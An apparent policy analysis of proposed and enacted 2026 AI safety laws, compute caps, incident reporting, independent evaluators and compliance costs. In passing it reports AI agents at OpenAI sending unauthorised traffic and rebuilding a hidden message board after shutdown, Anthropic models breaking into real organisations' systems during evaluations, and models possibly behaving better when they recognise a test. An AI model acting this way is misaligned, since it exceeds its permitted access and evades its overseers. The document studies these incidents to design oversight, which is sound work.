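Lifland and colleagues are most worried about the exemption for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Smaller models become more capable as methods improve, and a new one below the threshold may already be better than a larger model that is several months old. If companies could do their research with small models, neither the cap nor the delay would restrict them much. The bill also does not stop startups from using a large developer's newest model for AI research, and the results could then reach the developer.

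Violations could bring a daily fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves that percentage blank as well. Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill, and it includes no criminal penalties.

#### Early reactions

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27. He says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the risk of doing nothing is greater. He reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports the bill and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support it. The commentator known as Roon supports parts of it but is uneasy about caps based on a percentage of computing.

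The legislature does not start its main work until January 4, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026), leaving less than three months before SB 27's proposed start date in April. To meet that date, the bill would also need the two-thirds vote that California requires for urgent bills. Congress could also override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law, not yet formally introduced, that would block states from specifically regulating AI model development for three years.

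## How records would inform decisions to allow, limit or stop AI work

Under SB 27, a company would break the law if its recorded monthly figure exceeded the cap. Few other records have such a clear consequence. In the table below, a record's age is the time from the event to the day someone outside the company reads it. Incident notices are an exception, because their deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident.

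| Record | Who makes it | Who checks it | What it misses | Age when read | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal training report (2024 proposal) | Developer | Nobody; officials only look for gaps | Most internal use | Up to about four months in the earlier example | More questions, or a fine for not reporting |
| METR's investigation of OpenAI | METR and Redwood, using OpenAI's logs | The investigators, in part | Safeguards, training and earlier incidents | About six weeks | Nothing by law |
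| California incident report | Developer | Cal OES reviews it | Most incidents without an injury | Up to 15 days after discovery | A penalty for not filing or for a false statement |
| Illinois audit (from 2028) | Auditor, using company files | The auditor | Risks the company never promised to manage | Up to a year | Action over broken promises |
| EU incident notice | Developer | The AI Office, if it asks for more | Most near misses | 2 to 15 days after discovery | An evaluation, a fine or limits on the model |
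| Satellite estimate | Outside analysts | Other analysts, using permits | What the chips are doing | Often months | Questions about undeclared computers |
| Anthropic's filing for investors | Anthropic | Accountants, for the annual figures | How unreleased models behave | About a month for quarterly results | Legal action over false statements |
| Audited computing report (proposed) | Developer | Outside auditor | Mislabelled work and hidden chips | A few weeks | Enforcement of a computing cap |

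Almost all of these records originate inside the AI company, including the transcripts on which METR based its findings. Only the satellite estimates can be made without the company's help, and they provide the least information about what its models do.

The quickest records are also the least checked. An incident notice can reach officials within days, before anyone outside the company has compared it with the logs. METR's findings were much more reliable but appeared about six weeks after the events.

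The records differ most in what their readers can do. EU officials can restrict a model, while METR's report was public but nobody had to act on it. None of these records is publicly known to have stopped a training run or kept a model off the market.

### Four uses of a record

A record can support a decision to permit training or release in advance, impose a continuing limit, order an investigation or repair, or punish a false statement. Each decision needs different evidence, and some need it faster than others.

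Deciding whether to allow AI work is the most demanding of the three decisions, because officials have to judge harm that has not happened yet. Before training, there is no model to test, so they must rely on the developer's plans, its security and the results from its previous model. Before release, they need tests of the exact version customers will get, including its filters and tools, and they need the results in the few weeks between the end of training and the launch.

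Nobody knows how much testing is enough. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private evaluators partly because the necessary tests still have to be invented. The lack of tests is a good reason to fund more research, but it also means that any permission granted today depends heavily on judgement.

A continuing limit requires someone to measure the same thing repeatedly, by the same method, across all of a company's computers. The gap between reports also matters, because the 29-day training run in the earlier example could start and finish between two monthly reports.

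Officials need much less proof to order an investigation, because a mistaken one takes up only some of the company's staff time. A worrying transcript, a tip from an employee or a cloud bill that doesn't match the developer's figures would be enough. But they have to preserve the evidence quickly. At OpenAI, METR had to work without the main model and with some falsified transcripts. Within hours or days, officials should therefore order the company to keep the logs and a working copy of the model, even if the investigation takes months. Officials need more evidence to order a repair, because they have to know what went wrong.

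Punishment can wait for years, but it needs the strongest proof. Prosecutors must show that the company made a false statement, and sometimes that it knew the statement was false. For example, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid developers to "knowingly" make inaccurate statements in their release reports, but would excuse reasonable statements made in good faith. To prove a violation, prosecutors would need a dated copy of the report and a reliable copy of the logs behind it. Fines for lying come too late to stop a dangerous model, but they give companies a reason to write accurate reports, which officials use for their other decisions.

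### What a good record is worth

A simple example shows how much the quality of a record matters. All the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the company releases it, the harm costs 20 units. Stopping the release costs 1 unit, whether or not the model is dangerous. An official with no record can only compare the averages:

Proceed: 0.02 × 20 = 0.4

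Stop: 1

It pays to proceed, even though one model in 50 will cause serious harm.

Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The official has a record that flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, and the official stops the release of every flagged model. The table compares this record with one that flags only 40% of the dangerous models.

| Outcome | Cost per model | Record that catches 80% | Record that catches 40% |
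|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, stopped | 1 | 16 models, cost 16 | 8 models, cost 8 |
| Dangerous, released | 20 | 4 models, cost 80 | 12 models, cost 240 |
| Safe, stopped | 1 | 98 models, cost 98 | 98 models, cost 98 |
| Safe, released | 0 | 882 models, cost 0 | 882 models, cost 0 |
| **Total cost** | | **194** | **346** |
| **Average per model** | | **0.194** | **0.346** |

The better record cuts the expected loss by more than half, from 0.4 to 0.194. The weaker one cuts it only to 0.346, because it raises as many false alarms but misses three times as many dangerous models.

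A poor record can do more harm than good if officials always act on it. The false alarms cause 98 units of harm, and stopping each dangerous model prevents 19. The record therefore has to flag at least 5.2 of the 20 dangerous models, or about 26%, to be worth having.

Even with the better record, only 16 of 114 alarms, or 14%, concern a dangerous model. Stopping is still the right decision, because a 14% chance of losing 20 units is an expected loss of about 2.8 units, while stopping loses only 1. A court that required officials to prove that a model was probably dangerous would throw out nearly all of these cases, including most of the ones where stopping was worthwhile.

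A record also loses much of its value if it arrives late. If the better record arrives after half the harm has happened, each of the 16 dangerous models it catches results in a loss of 11 units instead of 1, and the average loss rises to 0.354. The better record is then worth slightly less than the poorer one delivered on time.

The outcome also depends on who makes the decision. A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would expect to lose 0.28 by ignoring an alarm and 1 by obeying it, so it would release the model and the record would have no effect. It would stop only if it expected to bear more than about 36% of the harm, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers.

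Nobody has measured what share of dangerous frontier models a real audit would catch. It could be low if models behave better when they recognise a test. People also disagree widely about the chance of danger and about what would be lost by stopping a release. At a 6% chance of danger, the official should stop the release even without a record, because the expected harm would be 1.2.

### Who could say no under the 2026 proposals

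Several federal proposals in 2026 were meant to connect evidence with a power to act, but none had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote proposals, and Dario Amodei published his own plan in November.

Some of the proposals rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Answers marked "probably" in the table are inferred from the proposal's general design.

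| Proposal | Who can say no | On what evidence | If the evaluator is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government, if a model is dangerous | Reports from independent verifiers | Release probably goes ahead |
| MONITOR Act | The government, before any release | Reports from independent verifiers | Release probably waits |
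| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Release and internal use probably wait |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | Release probably goes ahead |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the developer | Tests by CAISI | Developer may release |
| Amodei's plan | The government, for risky training | Risk assessments and outside tests | The waiting period may run out |

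#### The FRONTIER Act in July

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the bill on July 23 with support from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its strictest rules would apply to developers that had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine how the company used its models internally.

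The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, which would prevent the company from withholding a bad report. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to send an update. It would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, internal use or release. The Secretary could issue an order based on a preliminary judgement, and it could last up to 45 days. To extend it for a further 90 days, the Secretary would have to make a written finding, and each later renewal would require a new one. A company could face up to 135 days of suspension before the Secretary had to look at the facts again. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

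These rules would also produce a record of the government's own decisions. Each order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for ending the suspension. The Secretary would have to publish the final orders and the reasons for lifting them, with some redactions.

The bill's July text would have handled the Hugging Face incident much better than California's law did. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it within 72 hours. Officials could then have required a special assessment. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because it requires a present or impending risk of catastrophe, and the bill sets the same casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophe as California's law.

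Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and companies would not need to hire one until a year after Commerce had licensed the first. Even then, a large developer could release a model without waiting for the verifier's approval. It would need only a current disclosure statement, which lists its owners and contacts, and a report on the new model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the bill as "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached." That is a fair summary, although the "stick" would take effect about 18 months before most of the visibility requirements.

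#### The November revision

Trahan published a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act on November 19 (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December. The July text would have blocked states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Hashim and colleagues note that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place. The new version keeps independent verifiers and a government power to block dangerous models, but still sets no binding federal safety standards. The 45-day and 90-day limits come from the July text and may not remain in the bill.

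#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under a licensing system, a slow evaluation costs the developer money, so the developer has a strong reason to hand over its evidence promptly, but also a reason to press officials for quick approval. Approval before release would not, by itself, cover the months when a company was using the model internally.

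Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed too dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations. CAISI could also impose continuing limits, capping how fast capabilities grow and requiring a minimum level of human oversight.

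Most of this would start 18 months after the bill passed, but the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators might not have to be in place until July 2028. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would have to rely on news of incidents, voluntary disclosures and whatever the states were collecting. It would make sense to bring in the evaluators before the emergency powers start, or at least at the same time.

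#### The companies' proposals

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Requiring the government to go to court protects companies from officials who act on a whim or a grudge, but it could take too long in an emergency. Another difficulty, shown by the illustrative numbers above, is that officials may have good reason to stop a model long before they can prove it is dangerous.

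OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, points out that CAISI could not block a release and that the developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. If developers submitted six models and CAISI could test only four in time, the other two could be released without a completed evaluation, and CAISI could not block any of the four it had tested. The results could still embarrass a company into delaying a release, which may be what OpenAI intends.

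Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period is the most useful part of the plan for evaluators, because they would get time to work without first having to prove that anything was wrong. METR's experience gives a rough idea of how much time they need. It published its OpenAI report 28 days after the two sides agreed on the work, but its study of research speed at Anthropic took 77 days. A 60-day wait would have been too short for the second study, and a 90-day wait would have left 13 days to spare. If the evaluators needed more time, the government would have to use its blocking power on incomplete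 evidence or let the company continue. Allowing a short extension for good reason would avoid that choice.

#### Power without records, and records without power

Two smaller bills each address half of the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown. The department would still need a source of evidence to use this power well.

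According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how AI systems help develop their successors. Its supporters say it is meant to give the government visibility. CAISI could alert Congress to a sudden acceleration, but someone else would have to act on the warning.

The White House may bring outside auditors into AI companies sooner than any of these bills would. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to engage outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues.

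### Named owners for decisions

Good evidence and legal authority may still achieve little if nobody inside a company has the job of saying no. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that companies delegate control little by little until nobody can stop anything. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene in time to make a difference. Those people must also answer for failing to intervene.

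By this definition, warnings, audits and published reports are not control. A record provides "answerability", because someone can later ask a named person to explain a decision. Accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction.

They want companies to write a record before every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. It would cover five things:

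- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said
- who made the decision
- whether anyone could still stop or undo it
- what happened afterwards

A supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary naming the person responsible. Only the supervisor would see the names of those who objected, so that junior staff could object without fear. If the decision turned out badly, reviewers would ask whether it had been reasonable at the time. This is meant to protect people who took a sensible risk and to catch those who ignored a warning without giving a written reason.

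Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. Suppose a company finished a major internal model every 60 days but took 77 days to evaluate each one properly. After a year, it would have built six models and fully evaluated four. Comparing the two times would reveal this backlog, which no individual report would show.

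A company could begin publishing all this without slowing down or waiting for its rivals or a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat publication as only a first step. A contract would later give an outsider the authority to stop the company's work, and a law would eventually make that arrangement permanent.

#### What a decision record would have added at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic but did not understand its wider significance until July. Rosenbacke and colleagues want decision records to list the incidents a company classed as minor, so this one might have had an entry with a name beside it. The entry might not have helped, because an engineer who misunderstood the traffic would have recorded the same misunderstanding.

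The restart is a better test of whether a decision record would help. After OpenAI shut down the agents' message board, it resumed its evaluations, and the agents built another. METR's terms excluded OpenAI's response to the incident, so the public does not know who decided it was safe to resume, what evidence they had or whether anyone objected. A decision record would show all three. Writing it might also have led the person deciding to consider whether the agents could build another board.

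These records, like evaluators' notes, could become evidence in a lawsuit. Employees who know this may write bland entries that record no real disagreement. A supervisor could compare the entries with emails and messages from the time, but only with much better access to internal communications than OpenAI has given its embedded evaluators. Managers might also turn down reasonable projects to protect their reputations. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this danger to a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing very sick patients.

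### Whether transparency is enough

An opposing view is that publishing good records would be enough, and officials would not need the power to block AI work. Customers could avoid a careless company, investors could sell its shares, victims could sue and voters could complain. No official would have to predict which model was dangerous. In the illustrative example, this pressure could raise the company's share of the harm above 36%, and the company would then choose to stop.

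Several steps that AI companies took in 2026 without a regulator's order support this view. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. OpenAI gave METR more transcripts than it had first selected, and asked California to strengthen SB 53.

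But most of these steps came after agents had broken into somebody's systems. Public pressure also fades. OpenAI promised "employee-like access" in September, but by November this had become a much narrower programme. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups argued in a September letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. Schiff (2026) made a similar case, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, for a law that would put independent monitors inside AI companies.

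Markets and courts have particular trouble with very large or hidden harms. A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion in damage, so it would bear at most a tenth of the cost, well below the 36% in the example. Investors may also prefer speed because they have already paid for the chips. Customers in California and New York cannot react to incident reports because they are not allowed to read any of them. Anyone who wants to rely on transparency alone should therefore want far more publication than current laws require.

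The power to block a model doesn't guarantee an informed or publicly explained decision either. The EU had early notice of the Hugging Face incident and the authority to restrict a model, but it lacked much of the evidence and had announced no order by mid-October. Perhaps no order was necessary, but outsiders cannot tell. The US government did restrict an Anthropic model, then reversed the decision without explaining why. American officials may have had plenty of evidence, but they left no public record of how they used it.

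Transparency seems adequate for failures that are visible, repeated and small enough for a company to pay for, such as a product that often gives bad advice. But when a company is about to use a model internally and the model's failure could cause irreversible harm, someone outside the company needs both timely evidence and the authority to delay that use.

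## Whether reporting requirements slow beneficial development

Delaying an AI model that turns out to be safe postpones its benefits. Some critics of regulation argue that even collecting the records holds back useful work. Several of their points are reasonable, but they often treat writing a report as if it were as burdensome as waiting for permission.

### The argument against more reporting

Reporting takes up the time of the few employees who know a frontier model well enough to describe its risks, many of whom would otherwise be making it safer. Charnock and colleagues, who want developers to host embedded evaluators, accept that doing so "may slow or displace other work". Repeating a developer's tests also takes substantial time and computing power, and few outside groups can do it well, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft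 and OpenAI founded the Forum, so it represents the companies that would bear these burdens.

Reporting requirements may hurt small companies most, because a company needs lawyers and a reporting team however many customers it has. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the rules that Amodei proposed in November "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, also quote him as saying that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, complains in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state laws burden small developers, including those with no ties to the state.

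Each new state law can also add another form, deadline and definition. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street made a similar complaint to Congress and noted that Colorado's governor had asked Congress to override AI laws like his own state's.

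The legal risk of a frank report, described earlier, also gives companies a reason to write as little as the law allows.

Finally, any delay postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei (2026) wants companies to slow down, but he describes this drawback as forcefully as his critics do. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

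Many opponents of heavy regulation accept some reporting requirements. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* attacks the EU's AI Act but supports requiring frontier developers to publish safety and security protocols. Even Sacks wrote in October that some ideas in Anthropic's leaked bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The disagreement is mostly about who must report, to which government, and whether they must wait for a response.

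### Writing, waiting and slowing down on purpose

An AI law can slow a company down in three ways. Employees have to write reports, the company may have to wait for approval, and some laws limit the pace of development deliberately. Amodei's plan includes elements of all three. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the plan's five principles. Risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators would mainly produce evidence, while a speed limit on self-improving AI and a broader effort to pace the frontier would slow development. Someone could support the audits and still reject the speed limit.

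| Rule or proposal | Reports and checks | Approval before going ahead | Slowdown as an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal training rule (2024 proposal) | Quarterly notices and answers to questions | No | No |
| California and New York laws | Frameworks, release reports, incident reports | No | No |
| Illinois law | The same, plus a yearly audit | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Model and incident reports | No, though officials can restrict a model later | No |
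| FRONTIER Act, July text | Reports and a private verifier | No, though officials can suspend work in an emergency | No |
| MONITOR Act | Reports from verifiers | Yes, before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Tests by government evaluators | Yes, before internal use and release | Partly, through limits on capability growth |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators | The government could block risky training | Yes |
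| California's SB 27 | Monthly reports on computing | No | Yes |

Every law in the table that is already in force imposes only the cost of reports and checks, at least until something goes wrong.

Waiting can cost far more than writing. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion a year, or $186 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise that by 10%. Waiting 30 days for approval would then cost the company:

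$186 million × 10% × 30 = about $560 million in sales

Ten experts who each cost $500,000 a year could write reports for more than a century for that much money.

Delays in approval would also harm the public. Suppose a new model would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year. If approval took a month, and nothing else was holding up the research, about 8,300 people would die because of the delay. The wait would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an accident that killed ten million people by more than about 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,200. Sacks would presumably expect a much smaller reduction, since he thinks that fear of AI "is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Unlike an approval requirement, a reporting duty need not delay any treatment, because staff can write most reports while scientists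 are already using the model.

The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model show how badly an improvised approval system can work. Officials first restricted the model only for non-Americans, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on June 30, after Anthropic had changed the model's safety protections. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* complains that officials seemed to make up the rules as they went along. The Cato Institute (2026) fears that a permanent approval agency would punish companies that politicians dislike.

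In practice, a reporting duty can delay a product's launch. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator complained that it had not received enough information. Europeans got Bard in July, about two months after most of the world. European law did not require a licence for chatbots, but the regulator wanted more documents and could fine Google. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of delay by defining what a complete report must contain and stating that a company may go ahead once it has filed one.

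### What the reports might cost

There seems to be no official estimate of what a frontier developer spends to comply with California's law or the EU's duties on general-purpose models. The best-known official source, the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, was written before lawmakers added those EU duties and dealt with "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. For a system worth about €170,000, the Commission estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

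The figures for frontier developers are less complete. The Commerce Department expected the whole industry to spend 5,000 hours a year on its 2024 rule, which would cost $1.25 million at $250 an hour. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their simplest level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Neither figure includes the engineering work that new logging systems might require, and that work could easily cost more than the reports.

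The table compares the burden on two companies. The smaller has revenue of $500 million a year, the point at which most duties under the state laws begin. Each full-time employee costs $500,000.

| Yearly cost | Share of $500 million | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Simple audit, $600,000 | 0.12% | 0.0009% |
| Ten employees, $5 million | 1% | 0.007% |
| A hundred employees, $50 million | 10% | 0.07% |

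The same ten-person team takes up 136 times as large a share of the smaller company's revenue as of the larger company's, so Sacks is right about fixed costs. But a company with $500 million in revenue can probably afford the ten people, and it would have little reason to hire a hundred. The larger company could hire a hundred without investors noticing. Expense is therefore a weak objection for the biggest developers. The demand on experts' time is a stronger one, because even a rich company can't quickly hire another person who understands its newest model.

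The threshold matters more than the length of the form. Sacks warned that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in Anthropic's leaked bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". With the chip speed used in earlier examples, and a price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size would cost:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 × $2 = about $14 million

Many startups can raise that much, and the price will fall as chips improve. Sacks's concern is therefore fair for a rule based only on training compute. A revenue test like the one in the state laws would exclude most of these startups.

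### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have measured the effects of regulation much more carefully in other industries.

The most alarming numbers come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model to compare the market with and without the law, they estimated that the law reduced the benefit to users by about a third.

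However, the GDPR applied to a student with one app as well as to Google. It also limited apps' use of personal data, which many relied on to make money. A reporting requirement for a dozen rich companies would not cover small developers or restrict a source of revenue. The study is a good reason not to extend frontier rules to every small developer, but it is weak evidence about how reporting requirements would affect OpenAI.

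Size thresholds can themselves discourage innovation. Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used administrative records and patents to study firms around that size. Firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate. When demand for their products grew, they also responded with less innovation than other firms did, presumably because growth would have brought them under the rules. The paper estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by more than 5%, though the loss was in minor improvements rather than breakthroughs.

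An AI company might similarly try to stay under $500 million in revenue. But a company whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $450 million to $500 million in about eight weeks, and its investors would probably not want it to give up that growth to save $5 million. The French result is more relevant to an established company with steady sales that is deciding whether to train a large model.

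The closest comparison for AI audits is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires larger US public companies to pay an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls. In 2025, Congress's Government Accountability Office found that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when they lost their exemption from this check.

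Managers seem to dislike such rules much more than audit fees alone would explain. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) examined how many companies kept the value of their publicly traded shares just below the levels at which disclosure and governance rules begin to apply. From this, they inferred that the rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. That estimate covers many rules besides the audit, and probably reflects managers' time and legal risk as well as fees. Still, the researchers found that regulatory costs explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of US public companies.

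The audits also had benefits. The GAO reported in 2013 that exempt companies had to correct their published accounts more often than audited companies did. The two groups differ in other ways, so the audits may not explain the whole difference. AI audits would probably be less efficient at first, because financial auditors could use established accounting standards, whereas Bengio and colleagues found that AI had no standardised external audits as of February 2026.

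The evidence from British carbon reporting rules is more encouraging. From 2013, the UK required listed British companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no statistically significant change in gross profit margins.

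A study of plants in the EU's carbon market suggests that publishing a number can change what companies do without clearly hurting their business. But independent verifiers were already checking those plants' emissions, and AI has no equally reliable measure of danger. Companies can also save money by burning less fuel, while better monitoring of AI agents usually costs money. The study found no significant loss of margin, but that doesn't rule out a small one.

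### Cheaper ways to get the same evidence

Most of the objections have practical answers. Revenue thresholds protect startups from the largest costs but are difficult to set. As the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out, a broad definition imposes unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. A narrow definition could miss a dangerous model from a small company. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of California's failed SB 1047 feared that a fixed compute threshold would cause both problems as training methods improved. A reasonable compromise would be to ask smaller developers only for incident reports and audit only the largest.

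To reduce duplication, governments should first agree on what counts as a reportable incident, which would save more work than a shared form. If a developer's agent broke into another company's computers, the developer might face three different deadlines in New York, California and the EU. The White House is designing its own process, and Hoefer notes that three federal agencies published voluntary practices for AI incidents in October. New York and California ask for the same four items, so filling in the second form would take little time. Deciding whether the incident counts under each law would take longer.

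Congress could write that definition. OpenAI has proposed what the Institute for Security and Technology calls "reverse federalism", in which a federal law would adopt the approach of California, New York and Illinois and then override the states. This would remove a lot of duplication, but it would also stop California from closing the gap that the Hugging Face incident revealed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds the case for federal rules strongest in model development but thinks that overriding all state AI laws is probably unnecessary for now. A federal minimum would standardise the basics and let states go further. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act would do this.

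The patchwork of state AI legislation is less chaotic than critics suggest. Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* confirms the often-quoted figure of 1,000 state AI bills but calls the vast majority "not worthy of concern". For frontier models, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in five states' laws and bills.

Companies can reuse documents to meet more than one requirement. A system card already counts as a transparency report in California, and much of the same material could go into the model report for the EU. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outside testers save experts' time by repeating only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard contracts and a company employee who coordinates the evaluators' requests.

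Safe harbours can make reporting less risky, and aviation has used one since the 1970s. US pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days, although accidents and crimes don't qualify. The reports go to NASA, which removes the names, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which issues the penalties. Pilots and other aviation workers have filed more than two million reports. Removing names would protect AI companies less, because a description of the incident alone might identify the developer, but lawmakers could still have one office receive the reports and another issue penalties.

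Some objections would apply to almost any law. The Institute for Law & AI lists complaints about SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, including vague terms, underfunded officials and a shortage of auditors. It does not exactly dispute them, but observes that they "tip easily into fully general objections". The International Center for Law & Economics argues more specifically that detailed rules often do more harm than good when regulators know little about a new technology. That is a reason to be careful about detailed safety standards, but also a reason to collect reports, because regulators need some way to learn.

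Critics also worry that reporting requirements will let China catch up with American companies, but China imposes an approval step that California's law does not. It requires public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and more than 700 generative models had registered by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. The Chinese rules cover political content as well as safety, so they are not a model for a democracy.

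### The danger of keeping secrets in one place

A government file on the weaknesses of every frontier model would be a tempting target for hackers, who have attacked similar collections before. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's system for receiving US companies' financial filings and read earnings announcements before they were public. The SEC later alleged that traders made more than $4 million from the information. In January 2024, hackers got into a US government tool where chemical plants had stored their security plans. Officials found no evidence that the hackers had taken anything, but could not rule out that they had seen the plans.

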